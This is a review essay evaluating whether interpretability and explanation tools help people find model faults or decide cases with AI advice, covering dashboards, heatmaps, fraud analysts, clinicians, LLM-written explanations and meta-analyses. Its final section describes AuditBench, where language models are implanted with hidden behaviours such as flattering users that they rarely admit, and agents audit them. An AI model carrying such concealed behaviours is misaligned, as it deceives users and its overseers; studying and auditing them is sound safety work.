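In Kaur and colleagues' study, dashboard users were no more accurate than people with fixed charts and spent no more time on the questions, but they reported more effort and used more than twice as many hints. One What-If Tool user called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate", and an Explanation Dashboard user complained about how many clicks a small change took. Kaur and colleagues had hoped the dashboards would make people engage more with the model and think more carefully, but they concluded that both kinds of tool led to satisficing. Fixed charts seemed so easy to understand that people saw no need to look further, while the dashboards were so tiring that people fell back on their own assumptions.

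### How much of the gap is due to satisficing

In the published counts, people with a tool chose a tempting wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people without one, and the plainly wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 6%. Tempting answers account for about 7 points of the 17-point rise in errors, and plainly wrong ones for about 10. If satisficing were the whole explanation, most of the rise should have been in tempting answers.

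Some participants may have hurried. Everyone who finished received a $25 gift card regardless of their score, and the tool groups spent only about four minutes on the questions. Random guessing would produce 40% tempting wrong answers and 20% plainly wrong ones, which is not far from what these groups chose. Kaur and colleagues distinguish satisficing from choosing at random, but the answers are so close to chance that it is hard to tell how much of each occurred.

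A test of whether the kinds of answer differed between groups also found a large difference, but it put tempting wrong answers and plausible correct ones in the same category. People with tools chose plausible answers of either kind 60% of the time, compared with 39% for people without tools, and most of that increase came from correct ones.

### What the group without a tool had

The group without a tool still had access to explanations. Their notebook included code for ranking features by importance and for calculating how predictions vary with a single feature, though the second produced raw numbers instead of a chart. The notebook also linked to software for explaining single predictions. For the question about what the model predicted, the hint contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw straight away. Kaur and colleagues provided this help partly because they feared people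 would otherwise give up.

The experiment therefore compares people who were given ready-made charts with people who had to work for them. Those without a tool read more documentation and wrote more code, which may have taught them how the model worked. Hints cannot fully explain their higher scores, because dashboard users opened just as many, although the two groups' hints did not give the same information. The groups ended up nearly equal in size, so there is no sign that many of the less motivated people in the no-tool group gave up despite the help, which would have left an unusually diligent group.

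The difference in time is also hard to interpret. People without a tool had to find and run code, so they did not spend all of the extra 15 minutes thinking about the answers. Their times had a standard deviation of 17 minutes, compared with 2 to 3 minutes in the other groups, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average of 19.7 minutes considerably. But with 25 people the standard error is about 3.5 minutes, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

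Differences between the models matter less for the SHAP and What-If Tool groups, because Kaur and colleagues report that LightGBM's outputs matched XGBoost's. The GAM is a different kind of model, which could explain part of the gap for the other two groups.

The wrong answer options are a bigger problem. Kaur and colleagues wrote one for each question to match what stands out in a chart, and the tool groups had the charts from the start. This is a fair test of whether people fall for a superficial reading. But how much worse the tool groups did depends on how tempting the options were, and a data scientist at work doesn't choose from a list. The experiment is good evidence that practitioners with ready-made charts may answer quickly and badly, but much weaker evidence that the information in the charts does harm, since the group that did best had some of the same information.

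### Experience, confidence and ease of use

Kaur and colleagues also looked for characteristics that might protect people from satisficing, in analyses meant only to suggest hypotheses. People who knew more about machine learning, interpretability or their group's tool did not seem less likely to satisfice. But people who had spent more hours using interpretability tools chose fewer of the wrong answers that came from skimming a chart, as did people who had spent more hours with their group's model and tool. The effect was small, with experience accounting for about 9% of the variation in these errors. People who better understood what their tool could do also made fewer of these errors.

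Participants who found their set-up easier to use reported less effort and used fewer hints. More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers, more inclined to think the data contained errors, and less willing to see the model used in practice. All these correlations were between 0.25 and 0.30 in size.

Researchers have tested designs that slow people down. These correlations are poor support for making a tool harder to use or making people doubt themselves, because they combine all five groups. The group without a tool was both more accurate and less confident, so a correlation would appear even if confidence made no difference within any group. The dashboard results are also a reason for caution about making tools harder to use, since dashboard users worked harder and gained nothing.

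### Finding planted faults in image classifiers

The five questions mostly tested whether people could understand a model, not whether they could find faults in it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested fault-finding more directly in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants had some experience of machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company selling animal-recognition software. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

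One model was sound, and the others had planted faults. One had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow or a bamboo forest, because the researchers had edited the training pictures. Another had learned from wrong labels. In a third, the researchers had reset part of the network to random values. They also tested a model on breeds it had never seen. The heatmaps came from three methods: plain gradients, as in a saliency map; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture; and Integrated Gradients. These are the median ratings for three of the models:

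| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. The same was true of the reset network and the unfamiliar breeds. The heatmaps contributed little to these decisions.

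The model that relied on the background was the main test of the heatmaps. Most people noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model, much like the data scientist who saw income spike at age 38 and decided that it made sense. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method may reveal a fault without leading people to a reliable decision.

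They also tested the heatmaps without people, using a wider range of methods and a classifier of birds and dogs. The heatmaps marked the background when the model relied on it. But pictures with wrong labels in the training data produced much the same heatmaps as when their labels were correct, so an engineer could not use the heatmaps to find the wrong labels.

The human study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the heatmaps helped with the background fault. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may have relied on the predicted breeds because they were familiar with dogs. Someone who can't tell whether a prediction is right, such as an engineer looking at an X-ray, might pay more attention to the explanation.

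### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated what happens when users don't already suspect a particular problem, such as a model's reliance on the background, and so don't know where to look. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but has no real connection to the task. In one of their examples, a model that estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the image.

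They planted three such signals: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For a faulty model and a picture containing the signal, they measured how closely the heatmap matched an ideal one that marks only the signal. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for the tag across three datasets and four methods, but only between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur. When a sound model was given a picture with the tag, the heatmap also often highlighted the tag, even though the model did not rely on it.

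Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people for another dog-breed task. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 said they had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Participants saw predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or predictions alone:

- SmoothGrad heatmaps
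- scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as floppy ears
- the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction

They again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The medians were:

| | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
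| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed people with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for. This is right if working means leading people to reject the model confidently, but the explanations did have some effect. Uninformed people rated the faulty model 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one, a statistically significant difference. With heatmaps or TCAV scores, they also rated the faulty model lower than the sound one. Those shown influential training pictures rated both models 3, which suggests general caution rather than an ability to tell the models apart.

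Being informed mattered so much partly because TCAV users must supply pictures of each concept they want to test. If no one thinks to test for a hospital tag, the method reports only on other concepts, and those scores look much the same for a faulty model as for a sound one. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students instead went through the concepts a model used and marked the spurious ones. Users with such a list don't have to guess what the fault might be, as long as the list includes it.

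*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal them. A better score would show that an explanation contains a clue, but many people in the earlier experiment noticed a clue and did not act on it.

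### Experiments that found a benefit

Tools have done better when they helped users with a specific part of finding faults. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two algorithms that sort a model's errors into groups of similar pictures. A user looks at a group and describes where the model seems to fail, for example on stop signs in snow. The 15 participants saw groups from both algorithms and, for comparison, random sets of errors.

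The researchers did not take the resulting 180 descriptions at face value. For each one, they collected up to 40 matching pictures and calculated

gap = accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on pictures that match the description

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a set threshold, such as 0.2. For example, if a model detects stop signs in 70% of all pictures but only 33% of snowy ones, the gap is 0.37, so a user who described snowy pictures as a weakness would be correct.

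People were more likely to write a correct description when they saw groups from the algorithms than when they saw random errors. However, a description that fitted more of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct. For example, most of the errors in a group may show snow even though the model does well on other snowy pictures. This result calls into question earlier evaluations, which, as Johnson and colleagues point out, treated a group as useful if its pictures had something obvious in common. Different people also often described the same group differently.

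Another positive result comes from an experiment by Olson and colleagues, reported in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts examined an agent that learned by trial and error to play the video game Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. The proportion who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game screens on which the agent would act differently. Such screens suit this flaw well because they show which parts of the game affect the agent's choices.

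Newer experiments concern AI agents that carry out long tasks and leave records of their steps. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), participants tried to work out why coding agents had failed. Each person examined three failures, one with only the raw record, one with the record and an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with a purpose-built tool that provided a diagram, an explanation and recommendations.

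| Identified the root cause | Technical users | Non-technical users |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 42% | 18% |
| Explanation from a general-purpose model | 68% | 52% |
| Purpose-built tool | 89% | 76% |

People also understood the failures 2.8 times faster with the tool than with the raw record. These are large gains on a job that developers do in practice. However, some failures were harder than others, so the comparison depends on how evenly they were spread across the three conditions. The tool also provides a diagnosis, so a person could score well by repeating it when it was correct. The scores do not measure whether users would notice an incorrect diagnosis.

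*XAgen* (2025) compared a tool for investigating failures in groups of AI agents with ordinary logs and a monitoring program, but its eight participants, all from the developers' own organisation, only rated their experience. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts judged a model's predictions with the help of similar examples, which they rated at about 4.4 for helpfulness when the model was right and about 3.2 when it was wrong. Low ratings can be as misleading as high ones, because an example that doesn't seem to support the prediction may feel unhelpful but could be what the user needs to spot the error. Choosing more representative examples cut the average response time from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds per case, but speed is not a benefit if people also become less careful, as the practitioners with ready-made charts may have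 done.

Rachum and colleagues propose scoring explanation methods by how well they help a developer repair a broken agent, instead of using ratings or multiple-choice questions. Their planned test gives the developer the agent and an explanation method, then measures how well the agent performs after the attempted repair. In one case, an agent that cools a data centre has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The test compares each method's score with the scores of a developer who has no explanation method and one who has been told what the fault is. A plausible but mistaken explanation would raise the score only if it happened to improve the agent. Rachum and colleagues had not yet run the test when they published the plan in August 2026. The developer in their design is an AI coding agent, so the results may not apply to people.

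## Experiments in which people decide cases with AI advice

Many people who see explanations in their jobs are using an AI system's advice to decide a case rather than checking the model. They may be deciding whether a patient has pneumonia or whether an online order is fraudulent. In most experiments on such decisions, people given advice with an explanation have been no more accurate than people given the same advice without one. Explanations have often made people more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. The most favourable results come from explanations written by language models, but much of that evidence compares people given explained advice with people given no advice.

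### Why the comparison needs advice without an explanation

When people receive an AI recommendation with an explanation, the recommendation alone may account for all of the improvement in their decisions. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that "explainable AI" improved accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of them. The heatmap added only 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

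Researchers often leave out a group that sees the AI's predictions without explanations, which is needed to tell whether the explanations help. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, criticise a well-known study of five anaesthetists who used a system with SHAP explanations to predict dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with the system than without it, but the researchers did not test them with the predictions alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) counts 87 studies that compare people with and without AI, 76 of them with positive results. These are good evidence that AI often helps clinicians, but not that explanations do. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), still calls for studies that compare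 a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation.

Even with the right groups, overall accuracy can hide a change in behaviour. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore had people decide each case before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This design yields two rates:

- how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right
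- how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong

Suppose a doctor decides 100 cases this way. In 20 of them the doctor starts out wrong and the AI is right, and in 10 the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong. With plain advice, the doctor switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20 and keeps the original answer in 8 of the 10. With explanations, the doctor switches in 13 of the 20 but keeps the original answer in only 5 of the 10. The doctor gains three correct decisions and loses three, so accuracy is the same, but the doctor follows the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong.

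Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people with explanations based on important features, on similar examples, or on both. None of the three improved any form of reliance over advice alone. People who saw examples accepted more wrong recommendations, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand. In an earlier experiment that Casolin and colleagues describe, feature-based explanations helped people switch to correct advice but not resist wrong advice. Asking for a first decision may make people more careful, as it seemed to in one of the apartment-price experiments, so reliance may look better in the laboratory than in ordinary use.

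### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

In many early experiments, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the anaesthetists scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the system, but the system scored 0.81 alone. As with the fake hotel reviews, people can score higher just by agreeing with such a system more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In all eight, the AI would have done better by itself.

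Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. Participants earned more for correct answers and learned after each case whether they had been right.

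One group worked without AI advice. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had chosen as supporting the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. Some groups also saw an explanation supporting the second most likely answer.

People with the AI's help beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, but explanations did not add to this. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations written by a person instead of generated by LIME made no significant difference either, so the quality of the software was probably not the main problem. (Hullman and colleagues' re-analysis of the sentiment data also put the value of the explanations at about zero.)

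On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the reviews, the effect on overall accuracy is

change = 0.84 × (gain when the AI is right) − 0.16 × (loss when the AI is wrong)

so a gain of 1 point on correct advice balances a loss of just over 5 points on wrong advice. A result of "no difference" may therefore conceal a substantial drop in people's ability to catch errors. That matters where people are there mainly to catch errors.

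Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes by themselves and may have learned to trust the AI less after seeing it fail on easy cases.

The study also tested a compromise that gave reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and for one answer when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but were no more accurate overall. Doubting the AI helped only if they also found the right answer themselves.

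The comparison group in this experiment saw a well-calibrated confidence figure showing how likely the advice was to be right, which many real users don't have. Explanations might add more where no such figure is available. The reviews were also deliberately clear-cut, and the participants were not professionals.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two studies of three professional fraud analysts show most clearly the difference that realistic conditions can make. Their employer's client, a large online retailer, automatically approves orders that a model scores as safe and rejects those it scores as very risky. The analysts review the orders in between. In both studies, they first worked from the details of each order, then also saw the model's risk score, and finally also saw the six features that contributed most to that score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter,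 another feature attribution method for models built from decision trees.

The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or reject. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts, showed them new orders, and used the real proportion of fraud among reviewed orders, 15%. They also let the analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they could in their jobs. They added two control groups, one with explanations that listed features at random and one with explanations that listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds on an order's timestamp.

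| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
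| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 figures, a score alone appears to be harmful, and adding explanations appears to undo much of the harm. Leaving the explanations out seems better in the 2022 figures, where the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than random or irrelevant ones.

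Accuracy is a poor measure when only 15% of orders are fraudulent, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that rejecting a genuine order costs the shop 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay another way or may never return. Approving a fraud costs 3 times its value. A genuine order is worth 4 times its value, including the customer's future purchases. This gives

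revenue lost = (0.8 × genuine orders rejected + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all genuine orders)

with every quantity in dollars. Suppose there are 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Approving them all loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13.2%. An analyst who stops 8 of the frauds but also rejects 10 genuine orders is right only 83% of the time, yet loses just $2,900, or 8.5%.

The analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations as worse than the real ones and felt less confident with them, but this did not change their results. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but again decided no better. In interviews, they said the explanations had helped them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their past decisions.

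Amarasinghe and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast between the studies to experimental design, but the contrast is less clear than they suggest. They describe the accuracy gain from explanations in the 2021 study as statistically significant, whereas Jesus and colleagues reported that people were not significantly more accurate with explained scores than with scores alone. The studies differ most clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022.

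The share of fraud in the sample also does not explain the disagreement by arithmetic alone. The 2022 analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and 38% to 41% with real explanations, though each condition had only about 75 frauds, so this drop could be due to chance. If half of the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts had behaved the same way, they would have been about 69% accurate with the score and 64% to 65% with explanations. But they might have behaved differently. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve most orders, and that habit reduces accuracy more when half the orders are fraudulent.

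Both studies also have only three participants, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. In the 2022 study, the SHAP explanations came first and the random and irrelevant ones last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations. This could explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random features. The results give strong reason to be cautious about simplified experiments, but they are weaker evidence for ranking the methods.

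### Clinicians and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built mistakes into the AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, whereas the fraud analysts saw whatever mistakes a production model happened to make. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray.

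In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

| Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
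| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of heatmaps with the biased models at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a worthwhile benefit, but not one large enough to undo the harm. Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models partly so that clinicians can catch such errors, but this trial gives little support for relying on heatmaps for that purpose.

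A clinician who sees a bright patch over bone must work out for themselves that bone has no bearing on pneumonia but does reveal age, and that the model may be using it for that reason. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it conveys.

Trials that include only correct advice cannot detect this problem. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explained advice improved the judgement of clinicians deciding remotely whether patients had strep throat. The trial had 121 participants, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026). But the advice was always right, so accepting more of it could only help, even if clinicians did so just because the explanations sounded convincing.

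Heatmaps have worked better in visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps improved domain experts' performance on inspection tasks. One likely reason is that a mark on a suspected defect shows inspectors where to look, and they can then judge the spot directly, whereas the X-ray heatmaps required clinicians to infer something about the model.

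### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce explanations in sentences, which are easier to follow than a list of weights. The most encouraging trial with professionals used such explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

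| Advice | Radiologists | Gain over working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 5.0 points | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 2.5 points | 65% for its first choice |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 12.2 points | 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Part of this advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it right on one more case in 20, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4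 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. It was also not significant at the usual 5% level when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. With about two dozen people per group, the trial is too small to show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, depending on whether the justification was also wrong, but in only 30% with the reasoning. When GPT-4 gave only a diagnosis, they accepted wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning made them somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses but apparently no better at rejecting wrong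 ones. Doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, but a ready-made list may have discouraged the radiologists from thinking beyond it.

A language model's explanation can also be more forceful than the evidence justifies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. GPT-4o then explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Each of the 320 participants, recruited online, judged 20 cases from one of the two datasets and saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one style of explanation.

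Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and probably more with mildly persuasive ones too. The effect weakened with extremely persuasive explanations, which may have made people suspicious.

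Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive styles, though this difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. These last results come from exploratory analyses, but they fit what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words. Even a plainly worded reason can make people agree with an AI more often without helping them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones.

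The radiologists in the first experiment knew enough to check what they read, but most of the online participants in the second did not. A written explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. GPT-4o gave its prediction before its argument, so the argument may have been written to justify that prediction.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

In the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either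 comparison, and the researchers suggested that others in the field pay less attention to them.

In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall results were similar to the earlier ones, with a gain of 0.53 over unaided people and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the person and the AI. But the gain over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which seems to conflict with the team's earlier finding.

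The two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments. The 2024 analysis mostly concerned older systems that output a label or a number, with explanations such as highlighted words or feature weights. The update excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about SHAP or LIME. An explanation from generative AI is typically part of a written answer and may contain facts and arguments that the user did not have. In contrast, Hullman and colleagues proved that a SHAP chart adds nothing an ideal user could not work out from the inputs and the model. The update also has five times as many results as the 2024 analysis, so it could detect a difference that the earlier analysis missed.

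The 2024 analysis also required each experiment to report how well the AI did alone. The update did not, and only 171 of its 1,955 results include this figure. The update links explanations to larger gains over people working without AI, but reports no such link when the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations could be helping people catch up with a stronger AI without helping them correct its mistakes.

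Both analyses compare experiments that had explanations with other experiments that did not, so neither isolates the effect of adding an explanation to the same advice. If experiments with explanations also tend to use better models or more suitable tasks, they will show larger gains even if the explanations do nothing. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, step-by-step reasoning produced a gain of 12.2 points over no advice, which is the kind of difference the update pools. Its gain over a plain diagnosis was 7.2 points, and some of that was due to more accurate advice.

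In the update, crowd workers also gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). They may have been less motivated, or researchers may have given them different tasks. If fewer of the experiments with explanations used crowd workers, this could account for part of the apparent benefit of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so they could not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of using crowd workers. They describe these analyses as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, so chance is less of a concern than these other differences between the experiments.

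A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the AI's predictions alone did.

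## When the tool's user is an AI agent

Researchers now test interpretability tools on AI users as well as people, mainly because suitable people are scarce and can rarely take the same test twice. The problem is worst in audits, where someone investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Once the teams knew the answer, they could not audit that model again with a different tool. An AI agent starts afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same audit and change only the tool.

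Some AI agents stand in for human users, and their results are useful only if people would behave similarly. Others are the intended users, since agents may end up doing much of the auditing, and then it matters only whether the tool helps the agent.

### Screening explanations before a human study

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used AI stand-ins to choose which explanations to test on people. They generated many cases, each containing the information a participant would see and the correct answer to the participant's question. They trained a simple algorithm on some cases and tested it on the rest. If the algorithm cannot learn to answer the question from an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer, and a study with people would waste money.

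They tried this on three tasks, including Hase and Bansal's test of whether people can predict a model's output. After training on 16 cases, the algorithm was right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 82.3% without an explanation. The students in the original study were right 81.9% of the time with LIME and 70.7% without. The algorithm scored 86.3% when it was given LIME's feature weights without the prediction that LIME also displays.

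The second task was a what-if question about whether a model's price for a piece of furniture would go up if the piece were longer. The third was to judge whether a model had learned from income data containing the altered ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted. For each of these two tasks, Chen and colleagues also recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per explanation. The workers practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more.

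| Explanation | Furniture, algorithm | Furniture, people | Altered ages, algorithm | Altered ages, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm's furniture scores come from training on 16 cases, about as many as people practised on. With SHAP, even the algorithm did little better than guessing, so teaching people to read SHAP values more carefully would not have helped. The same is true of the GAM, but only because its display gave one number per feature instead of the whole curve.

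For the altered ages, however, the algorithm found the fault every time with SHAP or a GAM, while people were right about two thirds of the time. The explanations contained the answer, but people did not always identify it, even though they knew to look for a fault and had practised finding it.

In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many participants concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer piece would cost more. They made the common mistake of confusing how much a feature contributed to a prediction with the effect of changing that feature. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study. The algorithm could not have made this mistake because it learns only from cases and answers, so it would have performed the same with either wording.

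This kind of screening is therefore better at ruling out explanations than at showing that people will benefit from them. Chen and colleagues make this point and warn that small differences between the algorithm's scores may not carry over to people.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench tests tools by giving them to an AI agent that does the auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it rarely admits to. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

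The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations also had an extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each audit 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since someone acting on a real audit would have to find out which guess was right.

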